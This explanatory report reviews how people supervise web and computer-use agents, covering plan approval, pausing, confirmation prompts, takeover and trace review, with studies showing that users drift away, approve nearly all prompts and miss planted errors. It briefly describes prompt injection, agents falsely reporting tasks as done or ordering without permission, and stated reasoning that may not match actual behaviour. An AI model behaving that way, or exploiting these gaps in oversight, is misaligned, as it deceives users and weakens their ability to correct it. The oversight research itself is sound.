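# How People Supervise and Correct AI Agents That Browse the Web and Use Computers

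## What is a computer-use agent, and how can a person supervise one?

A computer-use agent is a language-model system that operates software through a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. One that works only inside a browser is called a web agent. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens pages, clicks buttons, fills in forms and reports back. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer web agents to the public. Some agents can also operate desktop applications. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use an application's windows and menus, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*.

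These agents make mistakes, and the user is responsible for them. According to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Google's help page for its web agent, users are responsible for whatever the agent does during a task, including unexpected purchases. Supervision, which many papers call oversight, means everything a person does to direct and check an agent before, during and after its work. It takes time, which people hope to save by using an agent. Watching every click saves little time, but an agent that is never checked will eventually buy the wrong thing. How closely a person should watch depends on how often the agent fails, and researchers have only recently begun to measure whether people adjust their supervision to the failure rate.

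### The agent's loop

A language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, turns that text into mouse movements and keystrokes. An earlier version of OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the cycle. The developer sends the model a task, and the model returns a list of actions. The harness carries them out in order, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. This repeats until the model returns no more actions.

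A user might ask an agent to book two tickets to a science museum for next Saturday. The first screenshot shows an empty browser window, and the model returns an instruction to click on the address bar and type the museum's name. The next screenshot shows search results, and the model picks a link. The model then selects the date, time slot and number of visitors and goes through the checkout, using a new screenshot to choose each action.

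Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the field, write that choice as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action:

π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, g is the user's goal (two tickets), c is the constraints (Saturday, nothing over $60), hₜ is the agent's internal record of the task so far, and oₜ is what the agent can observe at that moment. Many problems start with oₜ, because a screenshot shows only part of a page at one instant. A notice about a Saturday closure may sit just below the visible area, and the last morning slot may sell out between the screenshot and the click.

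Chen and colleagues divide the agent into layers of perception, decision and execution, and the ticket errand can fail in any of them. The agent may misread the calendar, choose a reseller over the museum's own site, or click a few pixels off and select Sunday. An attacker may also mislead the agent through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that the agent will follow them instead of the user's.

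*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also uses museum tickets to show why supervision is hard. The agent may select the wrong day, or the museum may be closed on the day the user asked for, and the user has to notice either error before correcting it. An agent that has chosen tickets for the wrong day can complete the checkout without getting an error message. The typical mistakes Google lists are just as mundane: putting the wrong quantity in the cart, placing an order without permission, and reporting a task as done when it is not.

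Agents can now also do more in each pass through the loop. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends that the company's GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts that bundle several actions, and look at the screen again after each small group. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes tools that some websites now offer for an agent to call directly, with less clicking or none. Chen and colleagues note that these higher-level actions are often easier to log, but that one mistaken call can do more damage than one mistaken click. Higher-level actions also give a person watching the screen fewer chances to object.

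### Where a person can act

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research, shows the full set of controls. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a lead agent, the Orchestrator, that assigns work to other agents: one operates the browser, one writes and runs code, and one handles files. The Orchestrator can also assign steps to the user, whom the system treats as another member of the team. The researchers tested the system in April and May 2025 with GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are far behind the models of late 2026, but its controls are less dated.

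Supervision can begin before the first click, with plan approval. Magentic-UI turns the request into a list of steps in plain language, such as "find Saturday tickets on the museum's website" and "add two tickets to the cart". The user can rewrite a step, ask for changes in the chat or have the system draft a new plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts. This is the easiest time to rule out resellers or settle which Saturday "next Saturday" is. The plan can't account for facts that nobody knows yet, such as a sold-out morning, so the system proposes a new plan for approval when the old one stops working. Approving a plan also settles very little about the individual clicks, because plans are short. The median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran.

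Once the agent starts, the user can watch it live. Magentic-UI shows the agent's browser beside a running text account of its actions, and animates each browser action so the user can see what is coming. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on live websites, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and failed runs 237 seconds, with something happening about every five seconds. A long run is therefore a weak warning sign, and the runs most worth watching also tend to take the longest to watch. Magentic-UI also lets people run several tasks side by side and marks any that need input, but a person who does this has mostly given up live watching.

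A person who sees the agent doing something wrong can pause it, correct it in the chat and let it continue. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 22 agent systems, points out that the usefulness of a pause button depends on what happens to the action already under way. The agent might abort that action at once or finish it first. If the action is a click on "Pay" for two tickets, an agent that finishes it first will buy them despite the pause.

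With confirmation requests, by contrast, the agent stops and the person responds. In Magentic-UI, every action first passes through a check called the action guard. The developers have labelled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so it triggers a request every time, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", and a second language model judges whether each click needs approval. Buying a ticket consists largely of clicks, and choosing Saturday in the calendar has the same label as pressing "Pay", so the second model has to tell them apart. Users can also list permitted websites, and the agent then needs approval to visit any other site, such as a ticket reseller.

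A request for human review can fail to appear if it depends on a model's judgment. Microsoft warns of this in its preview documentation for computer-use agents in Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents, and tells customers not to treat such requests as a fail-safe. Reviewers in Copilot Studio receive requests by email or in an activity panel, and the task stops if nobody answers before the deadline.

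In a takeover, the person operates the browser directly. Magentic-UI hands over control as soon as the user acts in the agent's browser window, which is useful for entering a card number or solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out. When the user hands control back, the agent's information about the page is out of date, so Magentic-UI reminds users to tell the agent what they changed. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, took no screenshots during a takeover, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. This protected passwords, but it also meant the agent did not see what the user had done, and it sometimes had to re-establish the run or ask the user to step in again.

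After the task, a person can review the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and screenshots. Magentic-UI collapses the actions of each finished step under a heading that the user can open, and it answers follow-up questions about the result. Feng and colleagues caution that the stated reasons may not match the process that produced the action. OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome and not rely only on the model's final answer. In the museum example, that means opening the ticket and reading the date.

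### The controls in products of late 2026

Operator, OpenAI's 2025 web agent, became part of ChatGPT agent, which had a "watch mode" meant to keep users watching on sensitive sites. The mode paused the agent when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Feng and colleagues doubted that this ensured much oversight, since a person can sit in front of a screen and still be complacent or distracted.

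The replacement does not require anyone to be present. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer that keeps working after the user closes the laptop or switches off the phone, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Anthropic made a similar change in 2026, when *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that a safety classifier, a program that compares each action with the user's request, would now approve actions by default. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two alternatives: a manual mode, in which the user approves each action, and a mode that skips approvals and automatic checks.

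| | ChatGPT cloud browser (OpenAI, November 2026) | Claude in Chrome (Anthropic, November 2026) | Gemini in Chrome auto browse (Google, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | None described | In the classic side panel's manual mode; none in the newer panel | User reviews the plan, then clicks "Start Task" |
| Default checks during the task | User approves each new website and any action that is hard to reverse | Classifier reviews each action; user approves sensitive ones, such as permanent deletions | User confirms actions such as sending messages or submitting forms |
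| Takeover | Yes, from phone or computer | None described | Yes, with a "Give back task" button |
| Paying for the tickets | Agent asks for confirmation in chat | Prohibited in every mode | Agent may ask the user to take over |

The companies differ on plan approval. Google's instructions had no such step in April 2026 but included one by July, while Anthropic dropped it from its newer side panel. All three companies, however, keep a person involved in the final payment. Anthropic and Google also still tell users to watch important tasks.

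Documented controls do not always work in practice. In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) describes trying OpenAI's cloud browser in August 2026. He got past a CAPTCHA by taking over on his iPhone, but at other times the agent asked him to take over and he could not, because the interface had frozen or the login panel never appeared. This is one reviewer's experience with a product that had just been released.

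### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is how strongly a person believes the agent will do the task as they want. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's work, such as accepting, checking or rejecting it. The two don't always match. For example, someone may doubt the agent and still accept the tickets it bought, because checking them would take longer than buying them did.

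Over-reliance is accepting the agent's work when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

- over-reliance = wrong results accepted ÷ all wrong results
- under-reliance = right results rejected ÷ all right results

Suppose an agent attempts the ticket errand 20 times and gets 15 right. Users accept all 15 correct results and 3 of the 5 wrong ones, so under-reliance is zero and over-reliance is 60 percent. Yet they judged 17 of the 20 results correctly, which is 85 percent accuracy. The better the agent, the more this accuracy overstates how well users catch its errors. If the agent gets 19 out of 20 right, a person who accepts everything unread is correct 95 percent of the time, with an over-reliance of 100 percent.

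Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the agent's actual reliability. A user who expects the first agent to succeed three times out of four has calibrated trust. But to catch errors, the user also has to tell good runs from bad ones. If the same user accepts three quarters of the results at random, the acceptance rate matches the agent's success rate, yet on average three quarters of the wrong tickets still get through.

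### How the studies work

In a within-subjects design, every participant tries every version the researchers are comparing, such as an agent with plan approval and one without. Each person serves as their own comparison, so the design needs fewer people than one that splits them into separate groups. However, participants learn as they go, so careful researchers vary the order of the versions.

The agent in a study may be live, recorded or partly human. A live agent responds to what participants do, but its runs vary and researchers can't control when errors occur. With a recording, every participant sees the same run and the same mistake, which makes over-reliance easy to count, but participants can't change what happens next. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher secretly or openly performs part of what the system appears to do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that earlier work on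 web agents often used this method because the technology did not yet exist.

Many of these studies report an effect size called Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread. For two separate groups of n₁ and n₂ people,

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s, with J ≈ 1 − 3 ÷ (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give g = −0.65 for the time people took to find errors with a redesigned trace, they mean that the average fell by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

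Estimates of g from small studies are very uncertain. With two groups of twelve, an estimate of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 1.3, which includes both a modest harm and a very large benefit. A within-subjects study of twelve people can give a narrower interval, depending on how strongly people's scores under the two conditions are correlated.

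## Do people keep watching while the agent works?

People mostly don't keep watching while the agent works. Researchers who record people during an agent's run find that they leave for other work, come back for a few seconds to check its progress, and leave again.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, logged 56 waits by people using an ordinary agent interface. People left the agent's browser tab during 26 of these waits and spent 35 percent of the waiting time in other tabs, although the median wait was 76 seconds. One participant texted a partner, shopped for a gift and caught up on email. The 16 participants all worked at a large technology company, and their agents built web prototypes or generated video clips, so nobody was supervising a computer-use agent. Waits for web agents may be longer, since successful Magentic-UI runs took a median of 114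 seconds.

The 35 percent figure probably understates how much people looked away. It excludes time spent in other applications, and people who stayed on the tab may not have been watching it. One participant used a phone because that kept the agent on the screen. People left the tab more often during the video tasks, where the interface showed little beyond a spinner, than during the prototyping tasks, where they could read the agent's reasoning and watch it write code.

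Pu and colleagues held separate interviews with 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watch a run to catch errors, and eleven said they switch to other work, so at least nine do both. Watching sometimes helped, as when one user saw an agent "looking at the wrong folder" and stopped it. Another user regularly missed the end of a run despite waiting for it.

### Foreground and background use

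*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the same habits with computer-use agents in mind. The researchers surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and watched three experts on computer-use agents demonstrate their usual work in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. Only the experts spoke from experience with agents that click and type. The researchers chose this mix because few people used such agents in 2025, when the agents were about 60 percent accurate even on basic tasks.

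Participants used the agent in the foreground, following its progress, or in the background, while they did something else. Twelve moved to other tasks when a job was long or complicated, and checked on it by switching windows with Alt+Tab or glancing at a second monitor. One checked constantly so as not to "lose my flow", which suggests that people check to keep their place in the work as well as to catch errors.

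The stakes affected whether people kept watching. One participant stayed with ChatGPT for important tasks, ready to pause it or revise the prompt. Another read the to-do list that Claude produced at the start and left once it looked right. Users of computer-use agents had another reason to leave, because an agent that moves the mouse gets in the way of anyone else using the machine. They often ran the agent in the background or on a remote computer, and sometimes discovered long afterwards that it had finished or got stuck.

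Participants had the most trouble when they came back to the agent, because they had to scroll through logs and chat histories to work out what had happened. This can be harder with a computer-use agent than with a text tool, whose output and record are both text. The agent changes what is on a screen, and the final screen may not show the actions that led to it. The experts described the feedback from existing agents as overwhelming, whether it was dense terminal text or a mixture of screenshots, actions and reasoning.

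### The Sidekick experiment

Sidekick is the display that Chang and colleagues built in response. A small window stays on top of whatever the user is doing and shows a one-sentence summary of the agent's progress, a thumbnail of its screen and a status colour. To set the colour, a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, compares screenshots from before and after each action. It judges whether the result matches the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. Most errors are actions that change nothing or change the wrong thing. Sidekick counts the number of errors in a row, e, and colours the window accordingly:

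- green while e is 3 or less
- yellow when e > 3
- orange when e > 6
- red when e > 8, at which point Sidekick also pauses the agent

In Sidekick, the window turns yellow after the fourth consecutive error, and the run stops after the ninth. The researchers based these thresholds on the errors they saw while developing the prototype. When the user returns, Sidekick keeps the agent paused and replays its actions in screenshots with a spoken summary. If the user stays to watch, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud and marks each click on the screen.

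The researchers tested the system on 30 people recruited at their university, with an average age of about 23. Each participant played a teaching assistant who had an arithmetic assignment due and scores to enter into an outdated grading system. The main task was the arithmetic, such as adding or subtracting two-digit numbers. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, copied the scores from a reference table into three spreadsheet columns of 16 cells. The researchers also instructed it to introduce two random errors into each column.

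Each participant completed eight sessions of eight minutes. They did both tasks alone in the first and last sessions. In the six between, they used each of three interfaces twice, in an order that varied from person to person. One was an ordinary chat window with the agent's messages. The second added a peripheral window with short text summaries and a colour that never changed. The third was Sidekick. The agent and its chat were behind the arithmetic window, so participants had to leave the arithmetic to look at them properly.

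A correct sum earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A correct spreadsheet entry earned 3 points, a blank earned nothing and a wrong entry lost 12. Correcting one of the agent's errors was therefore worth 15 points, as much as 15 correct sums. The researchers chose the 12-point penalty after pilot studies in which people overlooked the agent's errors when the penalty was smaller and avoided using the agent when it was larger. This suggests that how closely people watch depends on the penalty for an error. Because the researchers tuned the incentives, the experiment can't show how closely people would have watched if they hadn't.

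| Average per session | Alone | Chat text | Peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 115.2 | 148.4 | 138.6 | 162.4 |
| Spreadsheet score | not compared | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Spreadsheet errors | not compared | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Task switches | not compared | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds on the agent per switch | not compared | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 63.8 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

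People scored higher with Sidekick or plain chat than they did alone, while the gain with peripheral text was not statistically significant. Total scores were also clearly higher with Sidekick than with peripheral text. They were about 14 points higher with Sidekick than with plain chat, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.079, when the usual threshold is 0.05).

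The evidence for better supervision is stronger. Participants ended up with roughly half as many spreadsheet errors with Sidekick as with chat text, and their spreadsheet scores were 19.5 points higher. Both differences were significant. The reduction in errors explains nearly all of the score difference, since each error lowered the score by 15 points and participants averaged 1.2 fewer errors, which accounts for 18 points.

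Sidekick may have slightly disrupted the main task, arithmetic, although the paper concludes that it did not. Arithmetic scores did not differ significantly between the three interfaces (p = 0.22). But subtracting the spreadsheet score from the two-task total leaves about 64 points for arithmetic with Sidekick, compared with 69 with chat text and 70 with peripheral text. In a study of 30 people, that difference could easily be chance, but it could also reflect slight distraction. One participant complained of "too many things going on" and preferred the plain chat, and the researchers suggest that split attention may explain the narrow lead in total score.

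Participants switched tasks about once every 40 seconds and stayed with the agent for around ten seconds at a time. If each switch was one visit, they spent about 170 seconds of an eight-minute session looking at the agent with chat text, and about 110 with Sidekick. That is between a fifth and a little over a third of the session, even though missed errors carried a stiff penalty. Neither the number of switches nor the time per switch differed significantly between interfaces, so Sidekick users caught more errors without visibly watching more. However, glances at the small window did not count as visits, so some of the watching may have moved there.

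It is hard to tell which part of Sidekick helped, because the experiment tested all the features together. Twenty-one participants praised the colours for showing when to step in. But the colours respond only to long runs of consecutive errors, so two wrong scores in a column of 16 could not turn the window yellow unless they coincided with other trouble, such as an agent clicking repeatedly without effect. The replay or the written summaries may have exposed the planted errors.

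Peripheral text did no better than ordinary chat. One participant said the unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". Another could not do sums and read the summaries at the same time. With all three interfaces, participants reported a lower workload when they delegated the spreadsheet, but they still had to check it. One called monitoring "an extra task".

### What companies' logs add

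Laboratory participants know they are being studied, while companies can observe ordinary use on a far larger scale. The most detailed records, however, come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to compare newer and more experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to more than 40 percent.

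Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. In its view, new users who approve every action can object when asked for approval and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

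The technology news site The Decoder described the increase as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because the intervention rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let more than nine in ten turns run without intervening.

Neither rate measures whether anyone was watching. The logs record interruptions, so a person who watches attentively and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who has walked away. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. If experienced users also let the agent work for longer at a time, each turn gives them more opportunity to interrupt.

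These experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published in mid-February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Inside Anthropic, meanwhile, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help.

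Broader evidence comes from agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. About half of these agents' actions are software work. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the records sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved. The drop is still discouraging for anyone hoping that people watch most closely when the work is hardest. Anthropic suggests one reason is that approving each step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

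Many users also skip approval prompts or approve nearly all of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. When prompts appear, users approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic published these figures to defend replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in making manual approval look weak. The approval rate is also weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands were probably safe and an attentive user would have approved them too.

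An experiment described in the same announcement provides stronger evidence because the right answer was known. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. People blocked about 17 percent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them more careless than they would be at home, but that can't easily explain why refusals became less common later in the session.

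### Several agents at once

A person who runs enough agents at once can't watch them all closely. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many tasks users of OpenAI's Codex ran at the same time during the week before 11 June 2026. Around two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once. Among OpenAI's workers, only 10.7 percent never did, and 28.6 percent ran five or more at once at some point that week.

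OpenAI employees' use of Codex shows how far supervision can move from live watching. Employees at the 99th percentile of use accumulated about 71 hours of agent work per day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, including while the employee slept. These employees have unlimited use of Codex and more practice with it than almost anyone. Codex also does far more than operate a screen, and much of its work is coding. Most outside users had not reached that level of use by mid-2026, so parallel work can't explain much of the looking away among ordinary users.

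### Neglect, or checking at chosen moments?

People who watch less may have stopped supervising, or may be saving their attention for the moments that matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the pessimistic case that overseeing agents wears down the capacities that oversight needs. The falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers fits this argument. So does the remark of one non-technical user who couldn't tell what the agent was doing and told Pu and colleagues, "I basically trust it."

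*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides the best evidence for the other reading. It draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched in real time, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. Instead, before a run they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must not delete, drafted plans with it and split the work into small pieces. After a run they reviewed the code and the test results.

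The researchers attribute the lack of watching to developers splitting the work into small tasks. A small task ends quickly and is easy to check, so little is lost by waiting for the result. Interrupting was also of limited use. One developer found that an agent never got back on track after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. How closely developers paid attention also depended on the consequences of a mistake. One developer working on serious software read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

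All of this came from interviews, and people may describe a more orderly routine than they follow. But Claude Code's logs contain a similar pattern. The users who approve 97 percent of individual actions reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. Rejecting a plan may mean only that they wanted something different, but it does show that the same population can be passive about one kind of request and demanding about another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also found mixed habits among software practitioners. In its survey, 30.8 percent of respondents reviewed changes step by step, while several interviewees skipped the agents' displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention.

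*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) favours the optimistic reading of Anthropic's logs, describing oversight as changing form with experience. It also reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic consider approval fatigue, in which people grow used to prompts and stop examining them, a core weakness. These views are compatible, because a person can give up on permission prompts out of fatigue and still plan a task carefully.

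Checking at chosen moments, however, works only if people choose the right moments. Participants in the Sidekick experiment visited the agent often under every interface. With chat text, they switched tasks 13 times in eight minutes and still ended with 2.5 errors on average, so their errors did not come from checking too rarely. Better information about the agent's work roughly halved the errors without more visits. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had only rough cues for when to check, such as a run taking unusually long.

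Checking an agent's work at the right moment may not be enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervising coding agents kept running tests and inspecting outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. Software is comparatively easy to check because a developer can run a program and see whether it works. Someone whose web agent has filled in an insurance form has no tests to run and may have to reread the whole form.

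Pu and colleagues tried to give people a better reason to stay by adding a side chat to the agent's page. The chat listed decisions the agent had made without being asked, such as a formula it had chosen, and suggested ideas to explore during the wait. With the side chat, the same 16 people left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits, and six of them noticed a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. However, median mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and some participants found themselves watching the side chat instead of the agent.

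## How often do people step in, and why?

People who watch a web agent work still leave most of the steps to it. In CowCorpus, a record of 400 web tasks that 20 people carried out with an agent, participants took roughly a fifth of the steps on tasks the researchers set and a sixth on tasks they chose themselves. The set-up required them to watch, so unlike the people who switched to other tabs, they could see most of the steps they let the agent take.

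### The CowCorpus sessions

Each participant did 20 tasks, ten set by the researchers and ten of their own. The agent ran on GPT-4o inside CowPilot, a Chrome extension. Before each action, the extension highlights the part of the page the agent is about to use and shows the agent's reason. The person then has up to five seconds to object before the action goes ahead (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *CowPilot*). A run with six agent steps can therefore include half a minute in which the person can only wait or object.

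An intervention in CowPilot is usually a takeover, because the person corrects the agent by rejecting or pausing its proposed action and working directly in the browser. The extension records the person's clicks and typing, and a language model condenses them into a list of the same kind of actions the agent uses. The agent receives this list when the person hands control back. In Magentic-UI, by contrast, users have to tell the agent what they changed.

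Under the five-second rule, an action counted as approved if the participant did nothing for five seconds. The record therefore doesn't show whether a participant carefully considered the action and agreed with it or simply wasn't paying attention.

The participants were between 20 and 30 years old, and 18 of them used AI several times a day. Their ratings of their familiarity with agents covered the full range of a seven-point scale, with a median of 5. Each received $10 for a session of 60 to 90 minutes. Nearly all used some of their free choices to look things up. Some shopped, planned events, drafted posts or tried to trick the agent with hostile instructions.

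Participants could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit. They could discard a run in which the agent struggled and submit one that went more smoothly. This could lower the measured rate of intervention, although participants might also have submitted runs in which they had stepped in and corrected the agent.

### Four ways to measure an intervention

The researchers describe each person's behaviour with four measures: how often the person steps in, how much of the work they then do, how far into the task they do it, and whether they give control back. In their simplest form, for a task of T steps,

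- intervention frequency = K ÷ T
- intervention intensity = H ÷ T
- position in the task = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_K) ÷ (K × T)
- handback rate = R ÷ K

where K is the number of interventions, H is the number of steps the person takes, tₖ is the step at which intervention k begins, and R is the number of interventions that end with the agent back in control.

Suppose an agent needs ten steps to buy museum tickets. At step 4 it is about to pick a Sunday, so the user takes over, selects Saturday, confirms the time slot at step 5 and hands back control. The agent completes steps 6 to 8. When the payment page appears at step 9, the user takes over again and finishes the purchase in two steps. The user intervened twice in ten steps, so the frequency is 0.2. The user took four of the ten steps, so the intensity is 40 percent. The interventions began at steps 4 and 9, so their average position is (0.4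 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.65, or about two thirds of the way through. The user handed back control after one of the two interventions, so the handback rate is 50 percent.

A different user might leave the agent alone until step 7, then lose patience and do the rest. That user would take four of the ten steps, so the intensity is again 40 percent, but the frequency is 0.1, the position is 0.7 and the handback rate is zero. Intensity alone doesn't show whether a person corrected the agent or gave up on it.

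### How much of the work people did

| Average per task | Set tasks | Self-chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention intensity | 21.6% | 16.1% |
| Human steps | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Agent steps implied by the two rows above | about 5.8 | about 4.7 |
| Time the agent spent acting | 93.1 seconds | 71.7 seconds |
| Time the person spent acting | 23.9 seconds | 13.8 seconds |

The gap of five percentage points between the table's two columns could come entirely from which tasks people chose, rather than from greater trust in an agent with their own tasks. The self-chosen tasks were shorter, by nearly two steps on average. People probably picked tasks they expected the agent to manage, and some may have avoided anything it had already failed at.

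These averages don't match the dataset's totals. CowCorpus contains over 4,200 actions across 400 tasks. Humans took 1,476 of them, or about 35 percent, which is 3.7 per task. Averages of 1.6 and 0.9 over 200 tasks each would give only 500 human actions, about a third of the 1,476 reported.

The mismatch may arise because the total counts raw browser events and the averages count condensed actions. Typing a museum's name, for example, produces many keystrokes in the raw log but one action after condensing. This can't fully explain the mismatch, because the agent has no keystrokes to merge and its step counts differ too. The totals leave about 6.8 agent steps per task, while the averages imply between five and six. The published table also describes intensity differently from the researchers' formula, so 21.6 percent is best read as a rough share of the work.

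The timings give some independent support for the lower figures. People accounted for 20 percent of the action time on set tasks and 16 percent on their own tasks, close to the reported intensities. This support is limited because it is unclear how long a human step took. If people took 1.25 steps per task, each step lasted about 15 seconds, and if they took 3.7, each lasted about five. Both are plausible for someone filling in a web form. It is safest to conclude that people did between a sixth and a third of the work.

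On a set task, a participant acted for 24 seconds but had to be available to supervise the agent for nearly two minutes. When asked whether they had finished faster with the agent than without it, participants gave an average answer of 4.05 on a seven-point scale, which is almost exactly neutral.

### Do people have a style?

An average of 1.6 human steps could mean that everybody stepped in once or twice, or that a few people did a lot and the rest did nothing. The researchers found large differences between participants and sorted them into four styles:

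- Hands-off users watched and never stepped in.
- Hands-on users stepped in repeatedly to keep the agent on course.
- Collaborative users stepped in rarely and briefly, and usually handed control back.
- Takeover users tended to keep control once they had it and finish the task themselves.

They arrived at these groups with k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. The aim is to make

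Σⱼ Σᵢ∈Cⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

as small as possible, where xᵢ is the list of measures for person i, Cⱼ is group j and μⱼ is that group's average. A researcher who asks for four groups gets four, whether the people fall into four types or are spread evenly along a line. With 20 people, it is hard to tell which.

Some of the groups also appear to be tiny. The team reports training a model on 101 tasks and 793 steps from the collaborative group, or 7.9 steps per task. At 20 tasks per person, that is about five people. The hands-on and takeover groups contributed 296 and 131 steps, which suggests roughly two people and one person if their tasks were about as long. These counts may leave out some tasks held back for testing, so the groups could be slightly larger. But if the takeover group had only one or two people, its style can't be separated from their individual habits, tasks or luck with the agent.

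The same arithmetic suggests that about half the participants never stepped in. The processed data for the three groups that did covers 1,498 steps, or about 190 tasks, which is what nine or ten people would produce. Unless the researchers dropped many other tasks, the remaining ten or so participants never intervened, which would make letting the agent run the most common way to supervise it. Some of these people may have watched closely and had nothing to correct, and others may not have been paying attention.

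Hands-off users also pose a technical problem for the clustering. If someone never intervenes, the position of their interventions in the task and their handback rate are undefined, because both formulas divide by zero. Any value filled in is a convention, and k-means treats it like a measurement. Some people did not intervene, but how far their group lies from the others depends partly on the values chosen.

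The researchers describe the collaborative group inconsistently. In the CowCorpus model description, its members step in "usually later in the task", but elsewhere the researchers say they step in earlier. Models trained to predict when each group would intervene also give little evidence that the styles are distinct, since the one trained on hands-on users made the best-timed predictions for all three groups.

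A style should also persist across sessions. Each participant did one batch of 20 tasks with one agent, and only four came back for a later session, which used a modified agent. The data show that people differ a great deal in how much they interfere. But only repeated sessions, ideally with agents of different quality, could show that a given person is a takeover user and didn't just take over unusually often in one session.

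### Why people step in

The researchers give three reasons people intervene: the agent makes an error, the person discovers a preference partway through the task, or the agent reaches a page it can't handle.

Errors are the most obvious reason people step in. Huq and colleagues, who had used the extension themselves in an earlier test, found that people often intervened when the agent got stuck repeating the same invalid action. They also intervened when it did something plainly wrong, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. These errors are easy to see, and even someone who knows little about the task can notice an agent repeating a failed click. Errors such as choosing tickets for the wrong Saturday are harder to notice, and an intervention log contains only the errors that somebody noticed.

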